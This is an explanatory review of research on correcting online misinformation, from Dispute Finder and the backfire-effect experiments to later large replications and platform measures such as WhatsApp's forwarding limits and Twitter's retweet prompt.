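In June 2009 Intel released Dispute Finder, a Firefox extension that highlighted disputed claims in red while people read. According to *Intel program spotlights dubious online claims* (2009), its developer, Robert Ennals, said in an online video that people often don't realise they are reading only one side of the story. Ennals, Trushkowsky and Agosta (2010), in *Highlighting Disputed Claims on the Web*, pointed out that existing fact-checking sites did little for readers who didn't know a claim was in dispute. The woman with the post about lead would not look it up on such a site, because nothing about it strikes her as wrong, but she would see an alert on the page.

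The tool worked by matching words. Ennals and his colleagues built a database of 2,609 disputed claims, copying most of them from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and letting users add the rest. The extension kept a copy on the user's own computer, so Intel did not need to know which pages anyone visited. It stripped the common words and word endings from each sentence on a page and checked whether the sentence still contained every important word of a known claim. This method was fast but crude. For the example claim "margarine is healthier than butter", it would also highlight a sentence claiming the opposite, because the important words are the same. Users complained about mistaken highlights and disputed claims that the tool missed. Anyone who clicked on a highlight saw lists of articles for and against the claim. The highlight meant only that somebody credible disagreed,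 though some users took it to mean that the claim was wrong.

Garrett and Weeks (2013), in *The Promise and Peril of Real-Time Corrections to Political Misperceptions*, also set out a psychological argument for correcting false claims quickly before testing it. People form an overall judgment from what they read and forget most of the evidence behind it. If the woman finishes the post believing that boiling makes her water safe, she may keep the belief long after she has forgotten the post, and a correction the next day would have to undo it. A correction beside the claim might stop her from forming the belief.

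Ennals and his colleagues did not measure whether the tool made anyone's beliefs more accurate. They watched 24 people use successive versions of it, and wrote that these sessions were meant to improve the design, not to prove it correct. They also noted that people tend to trust publications that share their views, so a conservative might dismiss a correction from a liberal newspaper. But showing readers only the sources they already trusted could reinforce the echo chamber that the tool was supposed to break, and the researchers left this problem open.

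When they wrote, about 2,300 people used Dispute Finder every day. They had chosen to install a program that would contradict what they read. A platform that puts corrections on everybody's posts also has to deal with people who would never install such a program.

### Nyhan and Reifler's mock news articles

In *When Corrections Fail*, the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler (2010) tested how people respond to corrections that appear as a paragraph in a news story, which is how people usually encounter them. Earlier researchers had mostly presented the facts to participants as true. Nyhan and Reifler ran their experiments in 2005 and 2006 on undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest, who took part for course credit.

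In the first experiment, 130 students read a mock Associated Press report about a campaign speech by President George W. Bush in October 2004. The report quoted Bush's real defence of the invasion of Iraq, in which he cited a risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. A listener could easily conclude from his words that Iraq had possessed such weapons. For some students, chosen at random, Nyhan and Reifler added a paragraph about a Central Intelligence Agency report, whose investigators had concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and no programme to produce them when the invasion began. All the students then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that Iraq had held large stockpiles but had hidden or destroyed them just before the troops arrived.

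The correction reduced agreement with the claim among very liberal students, had no significant effect on moderate liberals and centrists, and increased agreement among students to the right of centre. Among conservatives, 64 percent of those who saw the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 32 percent of those who did not. Among everyone else, agreement was 13 percent with the correction and 22 percent without it.

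The experiment included only 33 conservatives. The two percentages would fit 6 students out of 19 and 9 out of 14, for example, and if 3 of those 9 had answered differently, the 64 percent would have been 43 percent. The question also left some room for evasion, because a student could accept that nobody had found weapons and still believe Saddam had hidden them.

In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler ran another study with 197 students, repeating the Iraq experiment with a simpler question and adding two other topics. A fifth test, on a claim from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, appears only in a footnote to their article.

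| Test | Claim | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2005 | Iraq had banned weapons and hid or destroyed them before the invasion | Conservatives believed it more |
| Iraq, 2006 | Iraq had a weapons programme and large stockpiles | Conservatives believed it less |
| Tax cuts | Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue | Conservatives believed it more |
| Stem cells | Bush had banned stem cell research | Centrists and conservatives believed it less; no significant change among liberals |
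| Afghanistan | The United States went to war there for a gas pipeline | No significant result |

The correction therefore backfired in two tests out of five. On tax cuts, agreement among conservatives, this time 60 people, was 36 percent without the correction and 67 percent with it. The correction gave figures showing that revenue had fallen after 2000 and only partly recovered, which the students had to interpret for themselves. Every version of the article also mentioned a recent surge in tax revenue.

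Nyhan and Reifler could not say why the Iraq result had reversed within months. Republicans generally had become less likely to believe in the weapons, and the Bush administration had moved towards other justifications for the war. The new wording may also have mattered. The correction had no significant effect on conservatives who named Iraq as the country's most important problem. This is weak evidence that commitment to an issue makes people resist correction, because there were only eight such conservatives and Nyhan and Reifler chose to look at them separately after seeing the main result.

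Nyhan and Reifler explained the two backfires by motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports what one already thinks. Conservatives who read the correction may think up arguments against it (counterarguing), and if they think up enough, they may end up with more support in mind for their old view than they started with. Nyhan and Reifler doubted that mere distrust of the press could cause a backfire, because readers who distrust a news agency should ignore its correction and keep their views unchanged. In 2006 they randomly labelled the articles as coming from the New York Times or FoxNews.com. The label made no significant difference, although students may hardly have noticed it. They did not measure counterarguing, so this explanation remained a guess.

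Nyhan and Reifler concluded in 2010 that corrections in news reports sometimes increase false beliefs in the group most likely to hold them. Many readers took this to mean that corrections generally do more harm than good. Nyhan objected to that reading in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), and by then larger studies had found backfire to be extremely rare.

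### Garrett and Weeks compare immediate and delayed corrections

R. Kelly Garrett and Brian Weeks, communication researchers at Ohio State University, designed their experiment with tools like Dispute Finder in mind. In Nyhan and Reifler's articles, the correction always directly followed the claim, so nobody could tell whether the timing mattered. In May 2011, Garrett and Weeks recruited 574 American adults from an online panel to test the effect of timing separately.

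Participants first rated their attitude to electronic health records from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive), and the average was 4.8. They then read an accurate article about the records, followed by a post that supposedly came from a widely read political blog. Garrett and Weeks had written the post and included false statements, for example that employers, insurers and government officials could look at anyone's records without restriction.

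They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group (201 people) saw no correction until the experiment was over. The delayed group (191) read the post, spent three minutes counting differences between pairs of pictures, and then read a correction attributed to FactCheck.org, a non-partisan fact-checking organisation. The immediate group (182) saw the post with its false statements in red italics and square brackets, a notice that a fact-checking service had found errors, and the same correction at the bottom of the page.

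Afterwards everyone rated how easy it would be for each of seven groups to access the records. The accurate answer was very easy for doctors and medical staff and very hard for the other five groups. Garrett and Weeks summed the seven ratings into a score from 7 to 49, with higher scores for more accurate beliefs. The delayed and immediate groups scored 3.3 and 5.2 points higher than the control group, respectively. Individual scores typically varied by about 8 points, so both corrections had a moderate effect. The difference between them was statistically significant, so immediate correction worked better on average, as the designers of Dispute Finder had expected.

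### Who gained from the immediate correction

The average hid a large difference between people who liked electronic health records and people who did not. Garrett and Weeks fitted a regression that allowed the effect of each correction to vary with a person's earlier attitude. If F is how far that attitude lies above or below the average of 4.8, the predicted accuracy scores are:

- no correction: 25.92 + 0.99 × F
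- delayed correction: 29.42 + 1.02 × F
- immediate correction: 31.16 + 2.06 × F

With no correction, each extra point of liking for the records goes with about one extra point of accuracy, as expected, since the false post attacked them. The delayed correction raises everyone's score by about the same amount. With the immediate correction, the link between attitude and accuracy is twice as strong. Someone who chose 1 on the attitude scale is 3.8 points below the average, so their predicted score with an immediate correction is 31.16 − 7.83, or about 23.3. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way.

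| Earlier attitude to the records | No correction | Delayed | Immediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most hostile (F = −3.8) | 22.2 | 25.5 | 23.3 |
| Average (F = 0) | 25.9 | 29.4 | 31.2 |
| Most favourable (F = 2.2) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 35.7 |

The immediate correction added 7.6 points at the favourable end, where people were already least inclined to believe the post. It added only 1.1 points at the hostile end, where Garrett and Weeks could not distinguish it statistically from no correction.

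The immediate correction failed but did not backfire. Even the most hostile readers scored slightly higher with it than with no correction. The regression predicts harm only for readers whose attitudes are more than about 4.9 below the average, and the scale stops at 3.8 below. These readers did worse with the immediate correction than with the delayed one, which can be mistaken for a backfire.

The figures for the most hostile readers are also the least certain. A score of 1 was far from typical, and the regression assumes that the effect changes in a straight line down to that score. The whole pattern depends on the extra 1.07 points for each step of attitude, and this coefficient has a standard error of 0.51. The data are therefore consistent with a true value anywhere from close to zero, where attitude would hardly matter, to about 2.

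### Counterarguing and distrust

Garrett and Weeks gave two possible explanations for why a correction might meet more resistance when it sits beside the claim. Readers who are told mid-post that the post is false might feel personally attacked and argue back. Placing the correction there also puts two sources in direct competition, which might make readers wonder which to trust, and people tend to trust the one that agrees with them.

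The researchers looked for counterarguing by asking participants to list up to ten things they had learned about the health records and to say how they felt about each. Both corrected groups listed fewer negative items than the control group. The immediate and delayed groups did not differ significantly, and participants' earlier attitudes made no difference to the effect of either correction on the lists. This counts against counterarguing as the explanation, but the measure was indirect. Participants might have argued with FactCheck.org as they read without including those arguments in a list of what they had learned.

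Participants in the two corrected groups rated how credible, persuasive and successful the fact-checking article was, which gave a trust score from 3 to 21. People who disliked the records trusted the article less, and the gap was wider when the correction was immediate. Garrett and Weeks's published regression predicts a score of about 10.7 for the most hostile readers when the correction was delayed and 9.3 when it was immediate. For the most favourable readers, it predicts about 15.8 with the delayed correction and 17.9 with the immediate one. The correction was worded the same way in both groups, so its placement seems to have changed how people judged it.

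These results fit quite well with Nyhan and Reifler's argument that distrust alone should lead people to ignore a correction, while counterarguing could push them in the opposite direction. Garrett and Weeks found distrust without counterarguing, and the resistant readers' beliefs stayed roughly where they would have been without the correction.

But it is less clear that distrust caused the resistance. Garrett and Weeks asked about trust after they had asked about beliefs, and one of the three trust questions was how well the article had discredited the claim of unlimited access to records. Someone who still believed the claim would naturally say the article had not discredited it very well. A statistical test supported the idea that attitudes affect beliefs through trust, but such a test cannot easily rule out that beliefs affected trust instead. Distrust also doesn't always make a correction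 useless. In *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024), warning labels reduced belief in false posts even among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers.

### From the experiment to a real platform

Participants had to keep the corrected page open for at least two minutes, and they typically stayed for three. Social network users could easily scroll past the same correction, so the average benefit would probably be smaller for them.

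The experiment is evidence about the timing of corrections. No participants were under a legal duty, and no group received a nudge without facts, such as a pause before sharing, so the experiment cannot show whether a law would work better than a nudge. It covered a single issue, which had received only modest news coverage, and each person saw one correction once. Garrett and Weeks thought repeated corrections might eventually wear down resistance. They designed the post to worry both conservatives, who might fear the government, and liberals, who might fear big business, but Democrats liked the records more than Republicans did from the start.

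Unlike the others, the delayed group also counted differences between pictures. Garrett and Weeks considered whether doing well at this task might have made people more confident and so more open to correction, but they found no link between performance on it and accuracy.

Garrett and Weeks suggested several ways to get around readers' resistance to corrections. One was to take corrections from sources that readers already trust, or to let people choose their own fact-checkers, which would answer the question Ennals and his colleagues had left open. Garrett and Weeks were not very worried about creating an echo chamber, because experts who disagree politically often agree on the facts. A platform would still have to choose a default fact-checker for people who didn't choose their own.

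Another suggestion was to fit the wording to the reader, for example by stressing the risks of a false belief to people who dislike risk. They warned that this would require collecting sensitive information about users, and that the same system could spread falsehoods just as effectively. Fitting the wording to the reader would also bring back the complaint about manipulation, which plain corrections mostly avoid. A third possibility they mentioned was to deliver corrections after people had read something that made them feel good about themselves, but the evidence for this was mixed. In experiments by Nyhan and Reifler, such encouragement made beliefs more accurate whether or not a correction followed.

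In *False Beliefs Persist, Even After Instant Online Corrections* (2013), an Ohio State University press release about the study, Garrett suggested that it might be better to deliver corrections later, when people are less defensive. His figures support this only for people who clearly dislike the records. The predictions for immediate and delayed corrections cross at an attitude of about 3.1 out of 7, and the delay makes everyone else somewhat less accurate. Platforms would also struggle to reproduce the delay, because participants in the experiment were still there three minutes later, while a user who has read a false post may have left. The advantage of immediate correction might not last either, since Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, found that fact-checks shown just after headlines worked better a week later than those shown alongside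 them.

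## 2016 to 2025: Larger tests of whether corrections backfire

In 2010 ABC News summed up Nyhan and Reifler's experiments as showing that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs. Others repeated the idea for years. In a passage on the limits of argument, the 2017 article *Nudges in a post-truth world* described backfire as repeatedly documented. This belief makes nudges look better. If the facts about boiling and lead would only make the woman believe the post more firmly, a platform would do better to slow her down and say nothing about lead.

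### Fifty-two issues and no backfire

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for issues on which corrections backfire. The final version of their article covers five experiments, more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and they deliberately chose polarised ones. None of the 52 corrections backfired. Participants read a politician's misleading statement, and some also read a correction. In one case Paul Ryan, then a Republican congressman, claimed that Barack Obama supported abortion at any time and under any circumstances, and the correction said that the number of abortions had fallen steadily during Obama's first term. Wood and Porter also reused the 2010 article about Iraq's weapons.

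Wood and Porter found no backfire on any of 52 issues, which rules out backfire as a common response to political corrections, but not as an occasional one. If corrections backfired on two issues in five, as they had in 2010, a run of 52 issues without a backfire would be practically impossible. If they backfired on one issue in twenty, such a run would still happen about 7 times in 100. Both estimates assume that the issues are independent and that the experiments were large enough to detect a backfire.

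They also had people score how directly each correction answered the claim before it. The reply to Ryan was among the least direct, since a president can hold an extreme view on abortion while the number of abortions falls. The 2010 correction on tax cuts was also indirect. Neither direct nor indirect corrections backfired, although an indirect one might expose the weakness of its own case and a very direct one might provoke more argument.

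In an interview with Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, the researchers did not dismiss motivated reasoning. People most readily accepted corrections that contradicted the other party, but most people across the political spectrum moved at least some of the way towards the facts.

Porter and Wood (2019) reported in *False Alarm* that corrections cut the share of inaccurate beliefs among their participants by nearly half. Republicans were harder to correct when a misstatement came from Donald Trump than when the same words came from another Republican. Loyalty to the speaker weakened the correction but did not reverse it. *Processing political misinformation*, a 2017 article that also dealt with Trump's supporters, found no backfire in either of its two experiments. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact also described backfire effects as rare in *Our "backfire effect"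 research review* (Sippitt, 2019).

### How a noisy question can look like a backfire

Larger studies could not by themselves explain why smaller ones had found backfires. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviewed the published cases and found that backfires appeared in different groups in different studies: conservatives in one, people with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines in another, and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, in a third. When Kathryn Haglin repeated one of the vaccine experiments with identical methods, the backfire did not appear. A real tendency to defend one's identity should show up in the same sort of person each time, so this pattern fits better with chance differences, which appear whenever researchers divide their participants into enough groups.

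Swire-Thompson and colleagues also found that 81 percent of the backfires in their review came from studies that measured belief with a single question. Backfires appeared in 37 percent of all single-question measures, compared with 8 percent of measures that combined several questions.

People's answers to a single question vary by chance, so a study that asks the same question before and after a correction can show a backfire that didn't happen. Suppose a man's real belief in a claim is about 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, but on any given day he might answer anything from 1 to 5. He first answers 1. A correction then lowers his real belief to 2, but he happens to answer 3. His score has risen by 2 points even though the correction worked. People who start near the bottom of a scale have more room to drift up than down, and statisticians call this drift regression to the mean. In one experiment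 with 315 adults, the people most favourable to vaccines seemed to turn slightly against them after a correction, and the researchers attributed this to regression to the mean.

The small number of conservatives is a more likely explanation for Nyhan and Reifler's result than regression to the mean, which cannot explain it because each student gave only one rating, after reading the article. With so few conservatives, the two groups may have differed before they read it.

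Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested the noise explanation in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. They asked Americans to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10, including one about the causes of the gender pay gap and one that Marmite, a British spread, is mainly meat. One group read a short correction after each claim, while a control group read none. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later, and the researchers counted the people whose belief had risen by 2 points or more.

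In the first experiment, with 388 people, 13 percent of the ratings in the corrected group rose by that much, compared with 24 percent in the group that had seen no corrections. The rises in the corrected group therefore don't show by themselves that corrections backfired. Belief in any one claim did not rise significantly more often with a correction than without one, and a second experiment with 532 people found the same.

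The researchers also measured how consistently people who saw no correction answered each question on the two occasions. Claims with less consistent answers seemed to backfire more often, with correlations between consistency and backfire of −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. Claims that people thought important, or believed strongly at the start, were no more likely to backfire, contrary to what the theory of motivated reasoning predicts. The participants came from an ordinary online panel, so the study provides little evidence about committed conspiracy theorists.

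### Repeating a claim in order to correct it

Psychologists also had a non-political reason to expect corrections to backfire. People tend to think a statement is truer when they have encountered it before, a well-established finding called the illusory truth effect. A correction such as "eating apricot seeds does not cure cancer" repeats the link between apricot seeds and curing cancer, so readers might later remember the link and forget the "not".

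The main evidence that corrections can backfire by repeating a myth came from an unpublished study of a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. People who had read it were less favourable to vaccination than people who had not. Later attempts to reproduce this kind of backfire have mostly failed. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports a small backfire in its first experiment, where people first met a false claim in its correction, and a second experiment to test whether it would recur. According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues' summary of the work, people who saw corrections of unfamiliar claims generally did not believe those claims more than people who had never seen them. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports another failure to reproduce a backfire, in a study that measured each belief with several questions instead of one.

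In a 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues called it unnecessary and possibly harmful for communicators to avoid repeating a myth, as they had often been advised to do, because people seem to revise a belief more easily when they see the false claim and the correction together. They still warned against headlines that state the myth and leave the correction to the text below, since many people read only headlines. This would also count against a platform placing only a "more information" link under a false post, because users who don't open it see only the false claim.

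*Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a review chapter, also questioned how studies usually test corrections. Researchers tend to compare people who saw a false claim and its correction with people who saw only the claim. A correction can look useful by that test and still leave people worse informed than if they had seen neither. This would matter a great deal for a platform that shows a false post, with a correction, to someone who would never otherwise have heard the claim.

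### Twenty-one false stories from the 2020 election

*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) included the missing group. It reports eight survey experiments with 17,681 people, run between September and November 2020, in the last stretch of the American presidential campaign. The researchers chose 21 widely shared false stories using figures from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact on which of its articles people were reading. On average, a story entered the experiments 13 days after it first appeared online. Participants saw the original post, video or fake article, and the fact-checks carried PolitiFact's own text, logo and verdict.

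For each story, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see nothing, the false story alone, or the story followed by the fact-check. Participants then rated the claim's accuracy and their confidence in that rating, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 100 (certain it is true). The false stories raised belief by 4.3 points on average. The fact-checks lowered it by 10.5 points compared with the story alone, so people who saw both ended up about 6 points below people who saw neither. Fact-checks significantly reduced belief in 20 of 24 comparisons and never backfired.

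This largely settles the doubt about the comparison, at least for stories already in circulation. Some of the people who were shown nothing in the experiment had probably come across these stories elsewhere. When hardly anyone has heard a claim, belief in it starts lower, so a correction has less belief to reduce.

When the researchers resurveyed participants at least a week later, 66 percent of the effect remained. After more than two weeks about 50 percent remained, although this figure rests on only six stories. Half of a 6-point gap is only about 3 points out of 100. Both percentages compare people who saw a story and its fact-check with people who saw neither. The researchers did not follow up with people who had seen only a false story, because they thought it unethical to leave them uncorrected and had shown them the fact-check at the end of the first survey.

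Other estimates of how much of a correction's effect lasts are a little lower. Coppock and colleagues cite two sets of experiments by Porter and Wood, one in three countries and one in ten, in which about 40 percent of the effect remained after two weeks. They also cite a study of claims about COVID-19 in which the effect did not last in the United States or Britain. How much of the effect lasts therefore seems to vary with the subject, and a single correction is unlikely to change a belief permanently.

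Democrats and Republicans both became more accurate, but when a false story suited their own side, Democrats changed their minds considerably more than Republicans. Coppock and colleagues suggest that Republicans may have more often seen the stories that suited them before the experiment, which would make those beliefs harder to shift, or that they trusted PolitiFact less. Their data do not show which explanation is right.

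People who enjoy careful thinking also responded more to the fact-checks. They spent longer reading them, and the researchers suspect that attention explains the difference better than ability does. A fact-check takes more patience to absorb than a false story, so the benefit could be smaller for everyone on a phone, where people read fast.

### Why false beliefs last when corrections work

Even if corrections generally work, many corrected claims survive. In a 2015 poll, 42 percent of Americans still believed that troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan, reconsidering his own earlier work, argued that such beliefs persist mostly because corrections seldom reach people and their effects fade quickly.

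In April 2011 Obama released his full birth certificate, and more people accepted that he had been born in the United States. By 2012 that share had fallen back to its earlier level. A birth certificate is about as conclusive as a correction can be, but people saw the news only briefly, and politicians and commentators they trusted kept repeating the rumour.

Corrections also tend to miss the people who saw the false claims. In the weeks before the 2016 election, most Americans who visited an untrustworthy website never opened a major fact-checking site. Only 3 percent of those who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy site also read the fact-check. Nyhan therefore wants fact-checkers to put more pressure on the politicians who spread false claims. In one field experiment, state legislators who received letters reminding them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations were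 less likely to make statements that others publicly challenged.

A platform can identify who is looking at a false post and show them a correction in real time, which a fact-checking website cannot do. This solves part of the problem of getting corrections to the people who see false posts, without any help from politicians. The effect of a correction can still fade, and how much it fades depends partly on when the correction appears.

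### Corrections before, during and after reading

Brashier and colleagues compared three times for showing fact-check tags in two experiments with 2,683 people. Participants read true and false headlines from social media. Some saw a tag reading "true" or "false" before each headline, some alongside it, and some immediately after it. A control group saw no tags. All participants judged the headlines a week later.

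According to MIT News, tags shown after the headline reduced wrong judgments by 25.3 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for tags alongside it and 5.7 percent for tags before it. If people without tags misjudged 40 headlines out of 100, people with tags would misjudge about 30 when the tag came after the headline, 37 when it came alongside and 38 when it came before. A possible reason is that readers who get the answer last have already formed an opinion, and learning that it was wrong makes the answer easier to remember.

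This only appears to contradict Garrett and Weeks, whose immediate correction worked better on average than the delayed one in 2013. The two studies used the same terms for different things.

| | Garrett and Weeks (2013) | Brashier and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| What people read | One post with several false statements | A series of true and false headlines |
| Correction with the claim | Red italics in the text, a notice, and an explanation at the bottom of the page | A one-word tag beside the headline |
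| Correction after the claim | The explanation, after three minutes of an unrelated task | The tag, immediately after the headline |
| When researchers measured belief | In the same session | One week later |
| Better timing on average | With the claim | After the claim |

In Garrett and Weeks's study, the immediate-correction group reached the full explanation at the end of the post, so the correction came partly during reading and partly just after it. Brashier and colleagues did not test a correction that arrives minutes later. Both results fit the view that corrections work best as soon as the reader has finished the claim, but the evidence for that exact timing is thin because no single experiment compared all these versions.

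The best time to show a correction so that people remember it may be a bad time for preventing shares. If the woman can share the post before the tag appears, she may send it to her friends before she learns that it is wrong. A platform that mainly wants to limit spread has reason to show the correction earlier, even if she remembers it less well.

### Warning labels and people who distrust fact-checkers

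In a study by Cameron Martel and David Rand, more than 14,000 Americans judged true and false headlines, and half of them saw warning labels on the false ones. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that the labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28 percent and willingness to share them by about 25 percent. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, willingness to share them still fell by more than 16 percent.

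These are relative reductions in survey answers. If 20 people in 100 would have shared a false headline, a 25 percent cut leaves 15, and a 16 percent cut leaves about 17. The labels were roughly a third less effective at reducing sharing among people who distrusted fact-checkers. That is much more encouraging than Garrett and Weeks's estimate that the immediate correction had almost no effect on the people most hostile to electronic health records. The comparison is loose, because hostility to a subject is different from distrust of fact-checkers.

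The 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues describes an experiment in which marking a claim as false, without giving reasons, substantially reduced belief in it. A weaker label may have much less effect. In another study they cite, a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed a headline reduced belief by about as much as seeing the headline once before had increased it. So a cautious label might not fully reverse the increase in belief if someone has already seen the story several times.

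Martel and Rand's participants also saw more complete labelling than any platform could provide, because the researchers knew which headlines were false. Real fact-checkers are slower and miss most of what circulates.

### Short corrections from other users

Ordinary users can correct posts that professionals never reach. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) tested how much these corrections help in a study of 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw a short comment from another user on four of the false posts, saying that the claim was wrong. For a second group, the comment also had a link to a news organisation's fact-check, showing its title and source. A control group saw no comments.

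Participants rated the accuracy of each post, and their willingness to share it, from 0 to 3. The largest average effect was a fall of 0.17 points, or 11.6 percent, in India. In the United Kingdom, no effect was larger than 0.07 points. Only two of the twelve comparisons across the three countries were statistically significant, both for Indian participants who saw the comment with a link. But all twelve estimates were in the direction of less belief or less willingness to share, which suggests a weak benefit and gives no sign of backfire. Adding a link did not clearly make the comments more effective.

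British participants hardly believed the false posts to begin with, so the comments had little to correct. Participants also could not open the links, and a longer explanation might have had more effect. On the other hand, everyone had to rate the accuracy of each post, which may have made them more careful than they would be on Facebook. Altay and colleagues expect users' corrections to work better when platforms display them as part of the post, as they do with notes that users write and rate.

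### Two harms with better support than backfire

Research since 2016 has not shown that corrections generally strengthen false beliefs, and nobody has identified a group in which they reliably do so. The evidence is stronger for two other possible harms, one involving false posts that carry no label and the other involving what people do after someone corrects them.

Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that warnings on some false posts can make false posts without warnings look more accurate, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Readers can show this effect while reasoning correctly. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 posts, 200 of them false, and the platform labels half of the false ones. Of the 900 posts without a label, 100 are false, or about 11 percent. A reader who expected 20 percent of posts to be false is right to trust an unlabelled post a little more.

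Labelling false posts can mislead readers who overestimate how many the platform catches. If 200 of 1,000 posts are false, readers who think the platform labels 90 percent of them will expect only about 2 percent of unlabelled posts to be false. If it actually labels 10 percent, the true figure is about 18 percent. Labelling would then lower belief in 20 false posts and raise belief in the other 180, so whether it did more harm than good would depend on the size of each effect per post.

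Altay and colleagues looked for such a spillover and found none. Belief in false posts without a comment was 0.04 points higher than in the control group when the comments on other posts had no link, and 0.06 points lower when they had one. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is reassuring about comments from strangers, but it is weaker evidence about platform labels. People don't expect other users to have checked every post, so a post without a critical comment carries little implied approval. A platform could weaken the effect by also marking posts it has checked and found true, as Brashier and colleagues did with their headlines, because readers could then see that an unmarked post has not been checked.

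The second harm appeared in *Perverse Consequences of Debunking in a Twitter Field Experiment* (2021), in which Mosleh and colleagues corrected users who had posted false news. The correction made them go on to share more low-quality, partisan and toxic content. This differs from a backfire as psychologists define it, because the experiment measured sharing and not belief. Someone can accept that a story was false and still respond to the embarrassment by posting angrier things about other subjects.

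In Coppock and colleagues' study, fact-checks moved beliefs by 10.5 points, but moved feelings towards the politicians and groups in the stories by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Someone who learned that a rumour about a judge was untrue felt almost the same about the judge. If correcting beliefs does so little to change feelings, there is no strong reason to expect it to improve what people post.

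Most experiments on corrections study readers, who have nothing to lose by changing their minds, but the Twitter experiment by Mosleh and colleagues studied people who had already shared a false story publicly. A reply under the post might inform a hundred readers and still make the person who posted it behave worse, which an experiment on readers alone would miss. The finding needs repeating on other platforms before anyone treats it as general, since the backfire effect also began with a striking early result. But it gives platforms a reason to prompt people before they post. A prompt would reach the woman privately, whereas a reply afterwards would correct her in front of the friends she was trying to help.

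## 2018 to 2022: Platforms slow down sharing and posting

Several platforms were already prompting people before they posted when Mosleh and colleagues published their Twitter experiment. WhatsApp, Twitter and TikTok each made sharing slightly harder, and Twitter also tried doing the same for insulting replies. According to MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020), this was a significant change for Twitter, which had long made sharing easier.

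An extra screen gives people time to reconsider, but it may also put them off sharing any post, true or false. It works partly by interrupting a habit, because many people share within a second or two of reading a headline. The added time helps only those who know enough to spot a problem, such as an old date or a strange source.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them, so it cannot label false ones, but it can limit how fast messages spread. In July 2018, after rumours on the app about child kidnappers had helped provoke mob killings in India, the company stopped Indian users from forwarding a message to more than five chats at a time. It applied the same limit worldwide in January 2019. From April 2020, a message that had already been forwarded at least five times in a chain could be forwarded to only one chat at a time.

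Later that month WhatsApp announced that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70 percent. This figure compares two periods without a control group, and it covers both true and false messages. The same limit applied to a hospital's genuine advice about washing hands and to the post about lead.

The forwarding limit is hard to classify as a nudge or a ban. It removes an option, which a nudge may not do, because nobody can forward a message to six chats at once. But users can forward the message again or copy the text into a new one. Reaching 20 chats takes four rounds under the five-chat limit and 20 under the single-chat limit. The five-chat limit is close to a nudge for someone who wants to warn three friends and may never notice it, but close to a ban for a campaigner with 200 groups, who would find either limit laborious to get around.

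### Twitter's two changes to retweeting

In June 2020 Twitter tested a prompt for people who were about to retweet an article they had not opened. The Media Roundup's *Can Twitter shame users to share better?* explained that the prompt asked whether they would like to read the article first, and that Twitter checked only whether they clicked through. A user could open the article, close it at once and retweet. That September, Twitter announced that people opened articles 40 percent more often after seeing the prompt. This figure is the company's own count of clicks and does not show whether anyone shared fewer false stories, since a user might open a false article about boiling away lead and find it convincing.

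The second change affected everyone who retweeted. On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter made the retweet button open a comment box. Adding a comment turned the retweet into a "quote tweet", but users could leave the box empty and retweet as before (MacRumors, *Twitter Kills Quote Tweet Prompt, Returns Retweet Action to Original Behavior*, 2020).

According to Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020), retweets then fell by 23 percent and quote tweets rose by 26 percent, for a combined drop of 20 percent. These figures imply that plain retweets had made up about 94 percent of the total. Out of every 1,000 shares before the change, roughly 940 would have been retweets and 60 quote tweets. Afterwards there would have been about 724 retweets and 76 quote tweets, a loss of more than ten retweets for every quote tweet gained.

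Twitter concluded in November that the change had slowed misleading information because it slowed sharing in general. It mentioned no control group and did not report whether false posts lost more shares than true ones. Events around the election could also have changed how much people shared. Twitter did check whether another election measure, a pause in recommending posts that users' contacts had liked, affected the prevalence of misinformation, and found no statistically significant difference.

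On 16 December Twitter restored the old button. Of the additional quote tweets, 45 percent contained a single word and 70 percent had fewer than 25 characters, so the company no longer believed that the prompt had made people more thoughtful. Twitter's statement, reproduced by 9to5Mac, also gave the 20 percent fall in sharing as a reason for stopping, although a month earlier the company had presented that fall as the benefit.

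In *Sharing News Left and Right*, the economists Ershov and Morales (2024) independently studied the change using more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. Retweets of these outlets fell by over 15 percent on average. The fall was no larger for outlets with a poor record of accuracy and may have been smaller. Retweets fell by about 20 percent for left-wing outlets and 5 percent for right-wing ones. If each side had started with 1,000 retweets, the left would have ended with 800 and the right with 950, raising the right's share from 50 to 54 percent even though the change applied to everyone alike.

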